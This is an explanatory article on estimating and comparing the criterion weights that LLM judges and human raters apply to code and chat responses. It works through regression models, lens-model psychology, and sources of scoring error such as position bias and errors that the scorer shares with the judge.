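# Comparing how automated judges and human raters weight rubric criteria

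## What it means for judges and humans to weight criteria differently

An automated judge is an AI model that evaluates other AI models' output. Most judges are large language models that a developer prompts with a question and two candidate answers to pick the better one. Others are reward models, which give an answer a single numerical score. Judges are faster than people and cost less, so developers use them to compare models and select good training data. But human preferences remain the standard, and judges often disagree with them. One way to find out why is to estimate how much weight people and the judge give each quality of an answer, then compare the two.

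Comparisons of judges and humans usually start with pairwise preferences. A human rater, a person whose preference or score serves as the standard of comparison, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. This pick is the overall verdict, given without reasons. To look for reasons, researchers write a rubric, a list of named qualities on which responses can differ. Each quality is a criterion. For computer code, the criteria might include clarity and functional correctness. A scorer, a person or model working separately from the judge, then compares the two responses on one criterion at a time and records a criterion score. For clarity, the score might be −1 if the first response is clearer, 1 if the second is, and 0 if they are equally clear.

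Researchers can fit a regression of verdicts on criterion scores to estimate how strongly each criterion predicts the verdict. A criterion's coefficient is its weight, and the gap is the judge's weight minus the human weight. When people value a criterion, a positive gap means the judge overweights it and a negative gap means the judge underweights it.

### Stated and revealed weights

Stated weights are the ones written into a rubric, for instance 60 percent for correctness and 40 percent for clarity. Revealed weights are the ones that a regression recovers from a rater's verdicts. The two can differ, because a rater may read the instruction and then decide in some other way. Often a rubric has no stated weights to compare with the revealed ones. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, told judges of code completions and chat answers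 to consider relevance, accuracy and style and to ignore length, but did not say how much accuracy should count relative to style.

People do not reliably report how they weight criteria. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) had participants estimate the intelligence of 100 persons from nine pieces of information, then divide 100 points among the nine according to how much each had mattered. One participant's points were close to the weights from a regression on their estimates. Another's were well off on three of the nine, even though the regression fitted that participant's estimates almost perfectly. So a rater can follow a very regular policy and still misdescribe it. People do somewhat better when they only have to recognize their policy. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*,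 cite experiments by Reilly and Doherty in which participants picked their own weights from several sets with fair success.

The same caution applies to a language model that prints a short explanation before its verdict. The explanations and the verdicts are separate outputs, and only the verdicts determine which response wins.

### Two judges with the same agreement rate

The most common summary of a judge's quality is its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the same response as the human. This rate can hide differences in how the judge and the human weight the criteria.

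In a hypothetical example, a human and two automated judges, J and K, each choose the better sample in 100 pairs of code samples. In 60 pairs, one sample is both clearer and more correct. In the other 40, one sample is clearer and the other is more correct. The human chooses the sample that is better on both criteria in 57 of the 60 pairs, and the clearer sample in 30 of the 40. Judge J chooses the sample that is better on both in the same 57 pairs, but the clearer sample in only 10 of the 40, all among the human's 30. Judge K gives the same verdict as the human except in 20 randomly chosen pairs, where it gives the opposite verdict.

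| Rater | Picks the favored sample (60 pairs) | Picks the clearer sample (40 pairs in conflict) | Agrees with the human (100 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 57 | 30 | – |
| Judge J | 57 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge K | about 46 | about 26 | 80 |

J matches the human on all 60 easy pairs, including the three where the human went against both criteria. On the 40 conflicts, J and the human both choose clarity in 10 and both choose correctness in 10, and they disagree on the other 20. K also disagrees with the human on 20 pairs, but on average 12 of them are easy pairs and 8 are conflicts, in proportion to the size of each group. Because these are averages, the table's figures for K are approximate.

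A difference in weighting can change which model a judge ranks first. Suppose that in the 40 conflicts the clearer sample always comes from one coding model and the more correct sample from another. The human prefers the first model by 30 to 10, and K prefers it by about 26 to 14. J prefers the second model by 30 to 10, so a ranking based on J's verdicts puts the wrong model first. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would make that ranking look more certain without correcting it.

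J and K also need different fixes. If K's reversals fall on different pairs each time, running K several times and taking the majority verdict will remove most of them. Repetition won't help J, which needs a different instruction or different training.

In an example this small, counting agreement separately for the two groups of pairs would show that J weights the criteria differently from the human. Real rubrics have a dozen or more criteria that overlap in every combination, so few pairs isolate a single criterion. Regression can separate their weights even when the criteria overlap. On these 100 pairs, it gives J the human's two weights swapped, while K's weights are both smaller than the human's but in the same order.

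### The lens model and policy capturing

Psychologists developed this kind of analysis for human judgment, using Egon Brunswik's lens model, long before anyone needed it for machines. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a person cannot observe tomorrow's weather or a stranger's intelligence directly and has to infer it from imperfect cues. The model links each cue to the true state of affairs, and the strength of that link is the cue's validity. It also links each cue to the person's judgment, and the strength of that link is how much the person uses the cue. A criterion in a rubric corresponds to a cue in this model, although the lens model literature uses "criterion" for the outcome that the person is trying to judge.

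Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, carried the model over to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists had estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond fitted a separate linear regression to each clinician's estimates, with four features of the responses as cues. According to Dhami and Mumpower, equations fitted on 39 of the patients predicted the clinicians' estimates for the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85. The weights also showed where clinicians went wrong, since some relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. (The bare idea is older still. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, who in 1923 proposed linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind".)

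A second study from Hammond's group is closer to the problem of automated judges. A physician and a psychologist used patients' psychological test results to predict how the patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. There was no objective outcome to check the predictions against, so Hammond compared the two regression models with each other. There is usually no independent measure of which chat answer or code sample is better either, so one can only compare two policies.

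This type of research is called policy capturing, or judgment analysis. Dhami and Mumpower describe a study of bail decisions that shows the standard design. Eighty-one British court judges decided 41 hypothetical cases that varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community, and then ranked the cues by importance. Seven of the cases were duplicates, which let the researchers measure how often a judge decided the same case the same way. They held back seven more to test the fitted models.

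Hammond and colleagues also found a way to divide accuracy into its sources. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write a person's judgment as a weighted sum of the cues plus an error term,

Yₛ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

and do the same for the true outcome, with weights of its own. The correlation between judgment and outcome is then

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

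In this lens model equation, Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum predicts the person's judgments. G is the correlation between the two sums, and it is high when the person's weights are similar to the ones that best predict the outcome. C is the correlation between the two sets of prediction errors, and it is often close to zero.

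In 1964, Hammond, Hursch and Todd applied the equation to an earlier study in which clinicians estimated the IQ of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. The original conclusion was that experience did not improve performance. In the reanalysis, the novice, intermediate and experienced groups did not differ in Rₛ or C, but G rose with experience, so the more practiced clinicians had better weights. Karelaia and Hogarth later collected such results for 259 task environments from 78 papers (the 2008 journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, has 249). On average G was 0.81 and Rₛ 0.80, so imperfect weights and uneven application of them reduced people's accuracy about equally.

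The same equation describes agreement between two raters if the second rater's scores replace the outcome, and it reproduces the puzzle of J and K for numerical scores. When C is zero, two raters with identical policies (G = 1) and R = 0.8 each have scores that correlate at 0.64, and so do two raters with different policies (G = 0.79) and R = 0.9 each. Researchers in this tradition call the first case, K's, false disagreement, because the raters share a policy and differ only because they apply it inconsistently. False agreement occurs when raters with different policies reach similar judgments because the cues are correlated, as clarity and correctness are in the 60 easy pairs. Almost any sensible judge will look well aligned on a test set full of such pairs.

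### Linear fit and the process behind it

Because these regressions succeeded, people were tempted to read them as descriptions of thought. Hammond, Hursch and Todd wrote that the clinicians' inferences were "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure both in function and in content". In 1996 Hammond retracted this and called the overemphasis on regression a sin of commission on his part.

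Hoffman explained that different formulas can yield the same predictions, so even a model that predicts every judgment perfectly does not identify the mental process behind those judgments. He called such a model "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula alone does not distinguish them.

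A rater can give the same verdicts as a weighted sum without ever trading one criterion against another. For example, a rater might always pick the more correct sample and consider clarity only to break ties. With criterion scores of −1, 0 and 1, the sign of 2 × correctness + 1 × clarity always matches this rater's verdict. A difference in correctness contributes 2 points, of which clarity can offset at most 1, and when correctness is tied, the clarity score decides.

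A good fit is also easy to get. According to Dawes, linear models work well whenever a higher value on each predictor goes with a higher value of the outcome, regardless of the other predictors' values, and the true relationships need not be straight lines. Most rubric criteria are things that everyone wants more of, so a decent fit is close to guaranteed. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper rated people's sociability from eight personality scales, and described a method in which some scales mattered only in pairs and only at the extremes. A model Hoffman built from that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scales reached 0.91. The psychologist's thinking may have been simpler than the description, or the weighted sum may have imitated something complicated. We can't tell which from the correlations, and Hoffman acknowledged that he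 had a sample of one. Nonlinear models do sometimes fit better. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reports a reanalysis of well-known data on psychiatric diagnosis in which models that include the scatter of a patient's test scores outperformed the linear one.

Human and judge weights are comparable only when both come from the same pairs and the same criterion scores, because a weight summarizes a rater's verdicts on a particular set of pairs. If a rater uses clarity only to break ties in correctness, clarity affects no verdicts in a set without such ties but decides most of the ties in a set full of them. A regression would therefore give clarity a different weight in each set, even though the rater follows the same rule in both.

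### The method in order

Mittal and colleagues built that requirement into TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation), a framework that applies the comparison to judges of code. They fitted one regression to developers' choices and a separate one to the choices of each of 13 judges, all on the same criterion scores, and found significant gaps on eight criteria. In general form, the method has these steps:

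1. Collect overall verdicts from human raters and from the judge on the same pairs, and measure how often they agree.
2. Choose the criteria.
3. Have a scorer compare the two responses in every pair on every criterion.
4. Fit one regression to the human verdicts and another to the judge's, using the same criterion scores.
5. Put the two sets of weights on a common scale.
6. Subtract the human weight from the judge's weight on each criterion, and compute a confidence interval for the gap.
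7. Decide by a rule fixed in advance which gaps count as different from zero, with an allowance for the number of judges and criteria under test.
8. Find out whether a flagged gap comes from how the judge compares responses on that criterion or from how much the comparison counts in its verdict.

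## Choosing the criteria and scoring the responses on them

A regression can give weight only to the criteria included in it, and it assumes that every criterion score is correct. If the criteria leave out something that raters care about, or if the scorer misreads the responses, the weights will be wrong no matter how carefully anyone fits them.

### Where criteria come from

The simplest source of criteria is a list that someone writes in advance, working from a style guide, a grading rubric or the research literature. Its author can't pick criteria to suit the results, but the list may miss what raters respond to. Mittal and colleagues sorted the criteria from their three coding settings into 16 themes, and 11 matched established measures of software quality, such as valid syntax and error handling. The other five, including instruction following and attention to the user's needs, had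 little precedent in those measures, so a list copied from a software engineering textbook would probably have left them out.

Another source of criteria is the reasons people give for their choices. People misreport how much each criterion counted, as Hoffman's participants did, but the list only has to include the qualities they had in mind, because the regression estimates the weights. However, written reasons take time to collect.

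A language model can also propose criteria by describing how responses differ. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated this for comparing two language models. A "vibe", their word for a criterion, is an axis with a description of each end, for instance from formal to friendly. The procedure has three stages:

1. Discovery. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and lists axes on which the answers differ. A summarizing step keeps the axes that come up most often.
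2. Validation. Two cheaper models score every pair −1, 0 or 1 on each axis. VibeCheck drops an axis if the two scorers rarely agree, meaning a Cohen's kappa below 0.2 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). It also drops an axis with a separability score below 0.05, because neither model then ranks consistently higher on it.
3. Iteration. A classifier uses the surviving axes to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs where the guess was wrong and proposes axes that are not yet on the list. After three to five rounds, new axes stop helping much.

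These stages favor axes that tell two models apart, which is a different aim from explaining preferences. Dunlap and colleagues tested the procedure on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Predictions of which model wrote an answer were right 80 percent of the time using the axes the procedure found, and 72 percent using ten axes that GPT-4o had listed beforehand. Both lists predicted the users' votes about equally well, with roughly 60 percent accuracy. The separability filter can even harm a comparison of weights. If each model is the clearer one in half the pairs, clarity has a separability of zero, and VibeCheck discards it even if it decides most of the votes.

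A proposer can also miss important qualities. Dunlap and colleagues ran VibeCheck on answers by people and by ChatGPT that 200 annotators had already compared. It recovered most of the annotators' observations but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts and that it takes questions literally where people pick up a hidden meaning. They suspect the proposer is the cause, because GPT models themselves have both weaknesses. This is a concern for studies of automated judges, since a judge may miss the same qualities as the proposer. Repeated runs also produce different lists of criteria, so researchers should fix the list before they fit any model.

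### The lists in TRACE

Mittal and colleagues drew up separate criteria for code completion, chat and code edits, using both GPT-4o's proposals and engineers' reasons for their preferences. They gave GPT-4o 30 samples in batches of five and repeated this three times, for 90 samples in total. Their prompt, adapted from VibeCheck, asked for subtle or surprising differences and told GPT-4o to avoid generic ones such as clarity, conciseness and formality. Three engineers reviewed 30 samples from each dataset and explained in detail which response was preferable. A model turned those explanations into general criteria, then merged them with GPT-4o's proposals into a final list of ten for each setting.

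The instruction to avoid generic criteria risked excluding an important one, because a generic quality can decide most votes. All three lists still include a criterion for clarity and one for conciseness.

Merging left several of the final criteria covering two qualities. "Error-Free and Clarity of Presentation", on the chat list, covers both bugs and formatting, so a gap on it could come from either. Other criteria apply to few pairs. "Visual Presentation", on the list for edits, covers contrast and spacing on a screen, so its weight presumably depends on the minority of edits that draw something.

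The engineers were also different people from the developers whose choices the regression has to explain. On 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of human annotators matched the original developer's choice for 83 percent of completions, 70 percent of chat answers and 67 percent of edits. The engineers' reasons are therefore a decent guide to what developers in general look for, but a weaker guide to why a particular developer made a choice.

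Some rubrics have different criteria for every task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and graded each plan on ten requirements that language models had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. Machine learning experts rated 84 percent of the requirements as at least necessary for a good plan. Expert review is a sensible check on any model-written list, although a necessary requirement doesn't affect which plan a rater prefers when both plans meet it. Researchers also have to group task-specific criteria into common themes before using them in a regression, because each column of scores must mean the same thing in every pair.

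### Scoring each pair

TRACE uses GPT-5.1 to compare the two responses on five criteria per request. The model compares every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. If it favors the same response both times, the pair gets −1 or 1. If the favored response changes with the order, the pair gets 0. A score that is still missing after three retries also becomes 0.

A score of 0 can therefore mean that the responses are equal on the criterion, that the scorer's answer depended on the order of the responses, or that the scorer gave no usable answer. The rule keeps position bias from being counted as a difference in quality, but it also gives a 0 when a real difference is too subtle for the scorer to detect.

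How often this happens depends on the scorer. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compare code responses one criterion at a time. It favored the first response in 44 percent of 75,177 verdicts and the second in only 32 percent. When they discarded the verdicts that changed after the responses were swapped, 55,511 remained, and the split was nearly even, with 40 percent for the first and 42 percent for the second. So about a quarter of the criterion verdicts were artifacts of order, and nearly 93 percent of the pairs had at least one such verdict.

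### Repeatability and validity

Mittal and colleagues ran the scoring twice and found a correlation of 0.905 between the runs. They took this to suggest that variability in the scorer does not affect the weights. The correlation shows that the same model with the same prompt gives mostly the same scores. It does not show that the scores are valid, which would require people to agree that the response with the higher clarity score is clearer. If GPT-5.1 regularly mistakes heavy commenting for clarity, it will do so in both runs, and the mistake will raise the correlation.

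*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an extreme case of a judge that is consistent but often disagrees with human raters. One of the models tested, Perplexity's Decider, returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. In two runs a few minutes apart, it gave identical verdicts on every repeated item. Yet on seven sets of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated on graded scales, it matched the human rating only 41 to 70 percent of the time.

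Li and colleagues describe an error that repeating the scoring might never reveal. The scorer compared two programs that print the patterns of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that evolves by a simple rule. One criterion was whether the user could change the number of generations while the program was running. Neither program allowed this, so the right verdict was a tie, but the scorer gave the point to the second program with high confidence. The verdict also passed the swap test.

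### Comparing two responses or scoring them one at a time

Instead of comparing two responses directly, a rater can score each on its own, and the analyst can then subtract one score from the other. This avoids position bias and takes fewer readings when the same responses appear in many pairs, since 100 responses need 100 readings but form 4,950 pairs. Many existing rubrics work this way.

Li and colleagues found that single scoring did badly on code preferences. They used Qwen2.5-VL-32B throughout, on 3,785 pairs from BigCodeReward, a benchmark of human choices between code responses.

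| Method | Agreement with human choices (%) |
|---|---|
| One overall verdict, no criteria | 60.4 |
| Criteria, yes or no for each response separately | 55.0 |
| Criteria, direct comparison of the two responses | 61.8 |
| Direct comparison plus all refinements | 66.3 |

The refinements include splitting criteria that end in a tie, running the swap test, and writing guidance on where the judge's reasons differed from people's.

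The 55.0 percent is the best result from several versions with separate scoring. That version combined the scores in a weighted sum, whereas the direct comparisons went to a final model for an overall verdict. When separate yes-or-no scores also went to a final model, agreement reached at most 53.3 percent, so the method of combining scores doesn't explain why separate scoring had lower agreement.

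A likely explanation is that yes-or-no scoring loses information. If both responses handle errors, both get a yes, and the difference is 0 even when one handles them much better. A ten-point scale would lose less, so these results are stronger evidence against coarse scales than against scoring responses one at a time. The results are also only indirect evidence about the criterion scores, because they measure how well the final verdict matches people's choices. Direct comparison is still the better default when the verdicts to be explained are themselves comparisons.

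### Random scoring error

Random errors in a criterion's scores pull its estimated weight toward zero. In a linear regression with one criterion, the estimated weight is the true weight times the reliability, which is the share of the variance in the scores that reflects real differences. If the correlation of 0.905 between GPT-5.1's runs is taken as the reliability, these errors alone shrink weights by about a tenth. The human weight and the judge's weight are estimated from the same scores, so both shrink by the same proportion, and the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

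With several criteria the damage spreads. Suppose that clarity and correctness correlate at 0.5 and that the scorer measures correctness perfectly but clarity with a reliability of 0.8. The human and the judge give correctness equal weight, and the judge underweights clarity. A linear regression would then return these values on average:

| Criterion | Human weight | Judge weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
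| Clarity, true | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| Clarity, estimated | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Correctness, true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correctness, estimated | 0.625 | 0.55 | −0.075 |

The measured clarity gap is a quarter smaller than the true one, and a small gap appears on correctness, where the true weights don't differ. This is because correctness partly stands in for the clarity that the scores fail to capture, and the human cares more about clarity than the judge does. Logistic regression and scores of −1, 0 and 1 would change the exact numbers but not the general pattern.

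### A missing criterion

A criterion missing from the list can still affect the weights of those on it. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that people seem to prefer for being engaging, when in fact its answers are more accurate and accurate answers happen to come across as engaging. If accuracy isn't on the list, the weight on engagement will include the effect of accuracy.

In a linear regression with one listed criterion, the estimated weight is

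estimated weight = true weight + d × weight of the missing criterion

where d is how much the missing criterion rises, on average, when the listed one rises by one unit. Subtracting the human equation from the judge's gives

estimated gap = true gap + d × gap on the missing criterion

If the human and the judge weight accuracy equally, leaving it out distorts both of their engagement weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays correct. The gap is distorted only if their accuracy weights differ. With d = 0.5, a human accuracy weight of 1.0 and a judge accuracy weight of 0.4, the engagement gap (judge minus human) is −0.3 even if both value engagement equally. With d = −0.5, it would be +0.3. A surprising gap on a stylistic criterion is therefore a reason to check what else correlates with that style.

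### Errors that the scorer and the judge share

Random error affects both sets of weights alike, but shared error does not. Suppose that a human and a judge both give clarity a weight of 1.0, each according to their own reading of it. The scorer has a reliability of 0.8 because it takes heavily commented code to be clearer than people find it, and the judge makes exactly the same mistake. The scores then match the judge's reading perfectly, so the judge's estimated weight is 1.0, while the human weight shrinks to 0.8. The judge appears to overweight clarity by 0.2, although it differs from the human only in what it takes to be clear. (A later section uses the judge's own criterion scores to separate these two things.)

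When people value a criterion, shared error pushes the gap upward, which exaggerates overweighting and hides underweighting. A judge with a true weight of 0.8 would show no gap in this example. A finding that a judge underweights such a criterion is therefore safer, as far as shared error is concerned, than a finding that it overweights one. In TRACE, shared errors are more likely because four of the 13 judges, the scorer and the model that proposed criteria all come from OpenAI.

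There is good evidence that language models share errors even across developers. Rao and Callison-Burch gave identical criteria to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and to Jev, a classifier-like model that works like the Decider. On all seven sets with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, average agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between models and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the labels. The pattern held when the Decider replaced Jev, when the language models judged a whole rubric at once instead of one criterion at a time, and when more expensive models replaced the cheap ones.

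Noisy human labels could produce some of this, because no model can reliably match labels that are partly chance. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore also counted how often the models gave the same wrong answer. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors, 12 from each set. The three language models repeated Jev's answer in 96 percent of their verdicts on those items, compared with about 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. However, on the sets with several raters, 62 of the 72 errors were on items where the raters themselves had disagreed, so some of the models' answers may have been reasonable.

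Goel and colleagues found that three frontier models were stricter than experts in judging whether research plans met each requirement. Three experts assessed plans for each of 100 research goals. When most of the experts said that a plan violated a requirement, each model agreed 89 to 98 percent of the time, but when most said that the plan satisfied it, the models agreed only 22 to 49 percent of the time. The experts tended to count a requirement as met when a plan addressed it imperfectly, whereas the models did not.

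Comparing two plans cancels only some of this strictness. If both plans address a requirement but only one does so in full detail, the experts would call it a tie, while a strict scorer would favor the detailed plan. If an equally strict judge also rewards the detail, its verdicts will match the scores when the experts' verdicts do not. This inflates the gap between the judge and the experts, just as the commented code did.

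### Checking and correcting the scores

The most direct remedy is to have people score a random subsample of the pairs on every criterion, without knowing the verdicts or the model's scores. Having two people score each pair shows how much humans agree with each other, which is a reasonable level of agreement to expect from the model. The model's scores should be compared with the human scores separately for each criterion and each score value, since a single agreement rate would have hidden the pattern that Goel and colleagues found. It is also useful to check whether the model's errors vary with something visible, such as length.

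This is practical for ordinary code or chat answers, where two people each judging 100 pairs on ten criteria make 2,000 short judgments. It is less practical for expert material. Goel and colleagues' experts spent 45 minutes on each research goal, 225 hours in total.

Using a scorer from a different model family than the judge is cheaper and removes the quirks of any one developer's models. Researchers can fit the weights with two such scorers and distrust any gap that appears with only one of them. But given what Rao and Callison-Burch found, a gap that appears with both could still come from an error that all the models make. The same doubt applies to VibeCheck's filter, which treats agreement between two models as a sign that a criterion is well defined.

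Statistical methods such as prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning can also correct estimates by combining a small set of human scores with model scores for every pair. For an average, the correction is a subtraction. If the model's mean clarity score over 500 pairs is 0.20, and its mean on 100 randomly chosen pairs is 0.05 higher than the human mean on those pairs, the corrected mean is 0.15.

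For weights, the correction goes into the equation that the regression solves. Logistic regression looks for the weights at which

Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Here xᵢ stands for the criterion scores of pair i, yᵢ is 1 if the rater chose the second response and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability of that choice according to the weights. Write gᵢ for the term xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) when it uses human criterion scores, and ĝᵢ when it uses the model's. With N pairs in total and n in the human-scored subsample, the corrected weights solve

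(1/N) Σ ĝᵢ + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ) = 0

where the first sum runs over all pairs and the second over the subsample. If the model's scores match the human ones, the second sum is zero and nothing changes. If they don't, the second sum measures how far the model's scores throw the equation off, and on average it cancels the distortion.

Researchers solve the equation once with the human verdicts and once with the judge's. Because gᵢ combines the judge's verdict with human criterion scores, errors that the scorer shares with the judge also drop out. Adjusting each pair's score and running an ordinary regression on the adjusted scores would shrink the weights again, because the individual adjustments add noise to the criterion scores.

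The pairs that humans score must be chosen at random. Design-based supervised learning lets some pairs have a higher chance of selection, as long as the researcher sets those chances and weights the pairs accordingly. The researcher can therefore send human scorers more of the pairs on which two scorers disagree. Neither method can add a criterion that is missing from the list, and both treat the human scores as correct, even careless ones. When the model's scores are poor, the corrected weights are still right on average in large samples, but they are hardly more precise than weights from the human-scored pairs alone.

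## Estimating the weights with regression

Once every pair has a score on every criterion, the regressions can be fitted. In TRACE, each coding setting has about 500 pairs and ten criteria, so the scores form a table with about 500 rows and ten columns. Mittal and colleagues fitted 14 regressions to each table, one for the developers and one for each judge.

### From a weighted sum to a probability

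Suppose that a rater values a response according to a weighted sum of its qualities plus noise:

V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ + e

Here q₁ to qₖ are the response's qualities on the k criteria, the w's are how much the rater cares about each, and e is everything else that affects the rater. The rater picks the second response if its value is higher than the first one's. The difference between the two values is

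V₂ − V₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + (e₂ − e₁)

where each x is the difference in quality on one criterion. A criterion score of −1, 0 or 1 is a coarse measurement of x, since a slight difference in clarity gets the same score as a huge one.

The usual assumption is that the noise, e₂ − e₁, follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The probability p that the rater picks the second response is then

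p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ)))

or, rearranged,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

The left side is the log-odds, or logit, of picking the second response. The intercept β₀ allows for a rater who leans toward one position regardless of quality. Each weight β equals the corresponding w divided by the noise scale, so a noisier rater gets smaller weights (the next section deals with this).

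### The 100-pair example solved by hand

Software normally finds the weights by searching for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. The example of the human and judges J and K has only two kinds of pairs and two weights, so the model can match the observed shares exactly and the solution takes a few lines. We assume that the order of the samples is random and that no rater has a position bias, so the intercept is zero.

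The human picks the better sample in 57 of the 60 easy pairs and the clearer one in 30 of the 40 conflicts, which gives two equations:

clarity + correctness = ln(57/3) = 2.94

clarity − correctness = ln(30/10) = 1.10

The clarity weight is half the sum of the two equations, or 2.02, and the correctness weight is half their difference, or 0.92. For J, the first equation is the same and the second becomes ln(10/30) = −1.10, which swaps the two weights.

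| Rater | Clarity weight | Correctness weight | Clarity gap | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.02 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Judge J | 0.92 | 2.02 | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| Judge K | about 0.91 | about 0.30 | about −1.11 | about −0.63 |

Exponentiating a weight gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds. Being clearer multiplies a sample's odds of winning the human's vote by e^2.02, or about 7.5, and being more correct multiplies them by about 2.5. A sample with both advantages has odds of about 19 to 1, or 57 to 3. When one sample is clearer and the other is more correct, the odds are 7.5 to 2.5, or 3 to 1, in favor of the clearer one.

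K has the same clarity gap as J, even though K is only a noisy copy of the human. A raw gap in logistic weights can therefore come from noise alone.

### Raters who give absolute scores

Some raters score each response on a scale, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. The simplest model for such scores is a linear regression,

S = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + βₖfₖ + ε

where S is the overall score and the f's are the response's own criterion scores. A weight is now the number of points that S gains when a criterion score rises by one.

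Linear regression treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not use the scale that way. Suppose a judge applies the same standards as a human but avoids the extremes, giving a 2 where the human gives a 1 and a 4 where the human gives a 5. The judge's scores vary less, so a linear regression gives it smaller weights on every criterion.

An ordinal regression avoids this by estimating where each rater draws the lines between scores. In its most common form, the probability of a score of j or lower is

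P(S ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τⱼ − β₁f₁ − … − βₖfₖ)))

where the cut points τ₁ to τ₄ separate the five scores. Merging neighboring scores removes some cut points but, if the model is right, leaves the weights unchanged on average. The judge who avoids extremes would therefore get the human's weights, though with less precision.

Weights from different types of regression model have different units, so subtracting one from another is meaningless. If the human verdicts are choices and the judge gives scores, the analyst can convert the scores into choices. Mittal and colleagues did this for the two reward models among their judges by counting the response with the higher score as the winner.

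### The intercept, and a test case from TRACE

With scores of −1, 0 and 1, the intercept is the log-odds of picking the second response when the two are tied on every criterion. An intercept of 0.41 means the rater picks the second response in 60 percent of such pairs. The intercept measures position bias only if the order of the responses is random. If one model's answers always come second, it also includes any preference for that model.

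TRACE's code completion data show how much can depend on this one term. They come from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that offers a developer two completions and records which one the developer accepts. Developers may accept the first completion without really looking at the second, so Mittal and colleagues kept only the cases where the developer accepted the second. As a result, the human verdict is "second" in every pair.

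When the human verdicts are all the same, a regression with an intercept can predict every verdict by making the intercept larger and larger, whatever the criterion scores are, so the human weights are undetermined. Some software will not fit the model to such data. A penalty on large weights would set all the human weights to zero, and each "gap" would then equal the judge's own weight.

Without an intercept, the regression can estimate the weights, because only the criteria can explain why the second completion won. Suppose the accepted completion is clearer in 250 pairs, less clear in 150 and tied in 100. If clarity is the only criterion, its weight is ln(250/150) = 0.51. Randomly swapping the order in half the pairs, and reversing the scores and verdicts to match, would give the same weight, because the order within a pair doesn't affect a model without an intercept.

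However, the judges' weights still depend on the order of the completions. A judge that always picked the second completion would agree with the developers on every pair in the original order, so its weights would match theirs on every criterion. If the analyst reshuffles the completions within each pair before the judge sees them, that judge's choices are no longer related to clarity, and its weight on clarity falls to about zero. It is therefore safer to reshuffle, and to include an intercept for any judge whose verdicts vary. The human intercept will be close to zero after reshuffling, but it does not measure the developers' position bias, because they chose before the shuffle.

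Reshuffling can't undo the effect of the filter. If some developers accept the first completion without comparing and the rest compare without bias, the filter removes the careless developers and the estimated weights are right. But if every developer leans toward the first completion, with an intercept of −1, and clarity has a true weight of 1, a developer accepts the second completion 50 percent of the time when it is clearer and 12 percent of the time when it is less clear. If both kinds of pair were equally common before the filter, the filtered data contain 4.2 clearer completions for every less clear one, and the estimated weight is ln(4.2) = 1.43. As the lean gets stronger, the estimate approaches 2, twice the true weight. The judges' verdicts did not go through this filter, so the judges would seem to underweight clarity.

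The paper mentions neither an intercept nor a reshuffle for these regressions. It reports that judges underweight the readability of completions. If the human weights had been zero, judges could only underweight readability by penalizing readable code, which seems unlikely. It is more likely that the model had no intercept or the pairs were reshuffled, but anyone reusing these weights should confirm this in the public code.

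### Signs, ties and inconsistent verdicts

The coding of the scores and verdicts determines the sign of every weight. In the TRACE paper, a criterion score of −1 means that the first response is better, while a verdict of 1 means that the rater preferred the first response. Fitting the regression to these values as coded would give negative weights to the qualities that raters like. A judge that gives clarity more weight than people do would then have a negative gap, although in the paper a negative gap means underweighting. Reversing the verdicts before fitting solves the problem, and Mittal and colleagues may have done so without mentioning it. A quick way to check the signs is to see whether a quality that nearly everyone wants, such as correctness, has a positive human weight.

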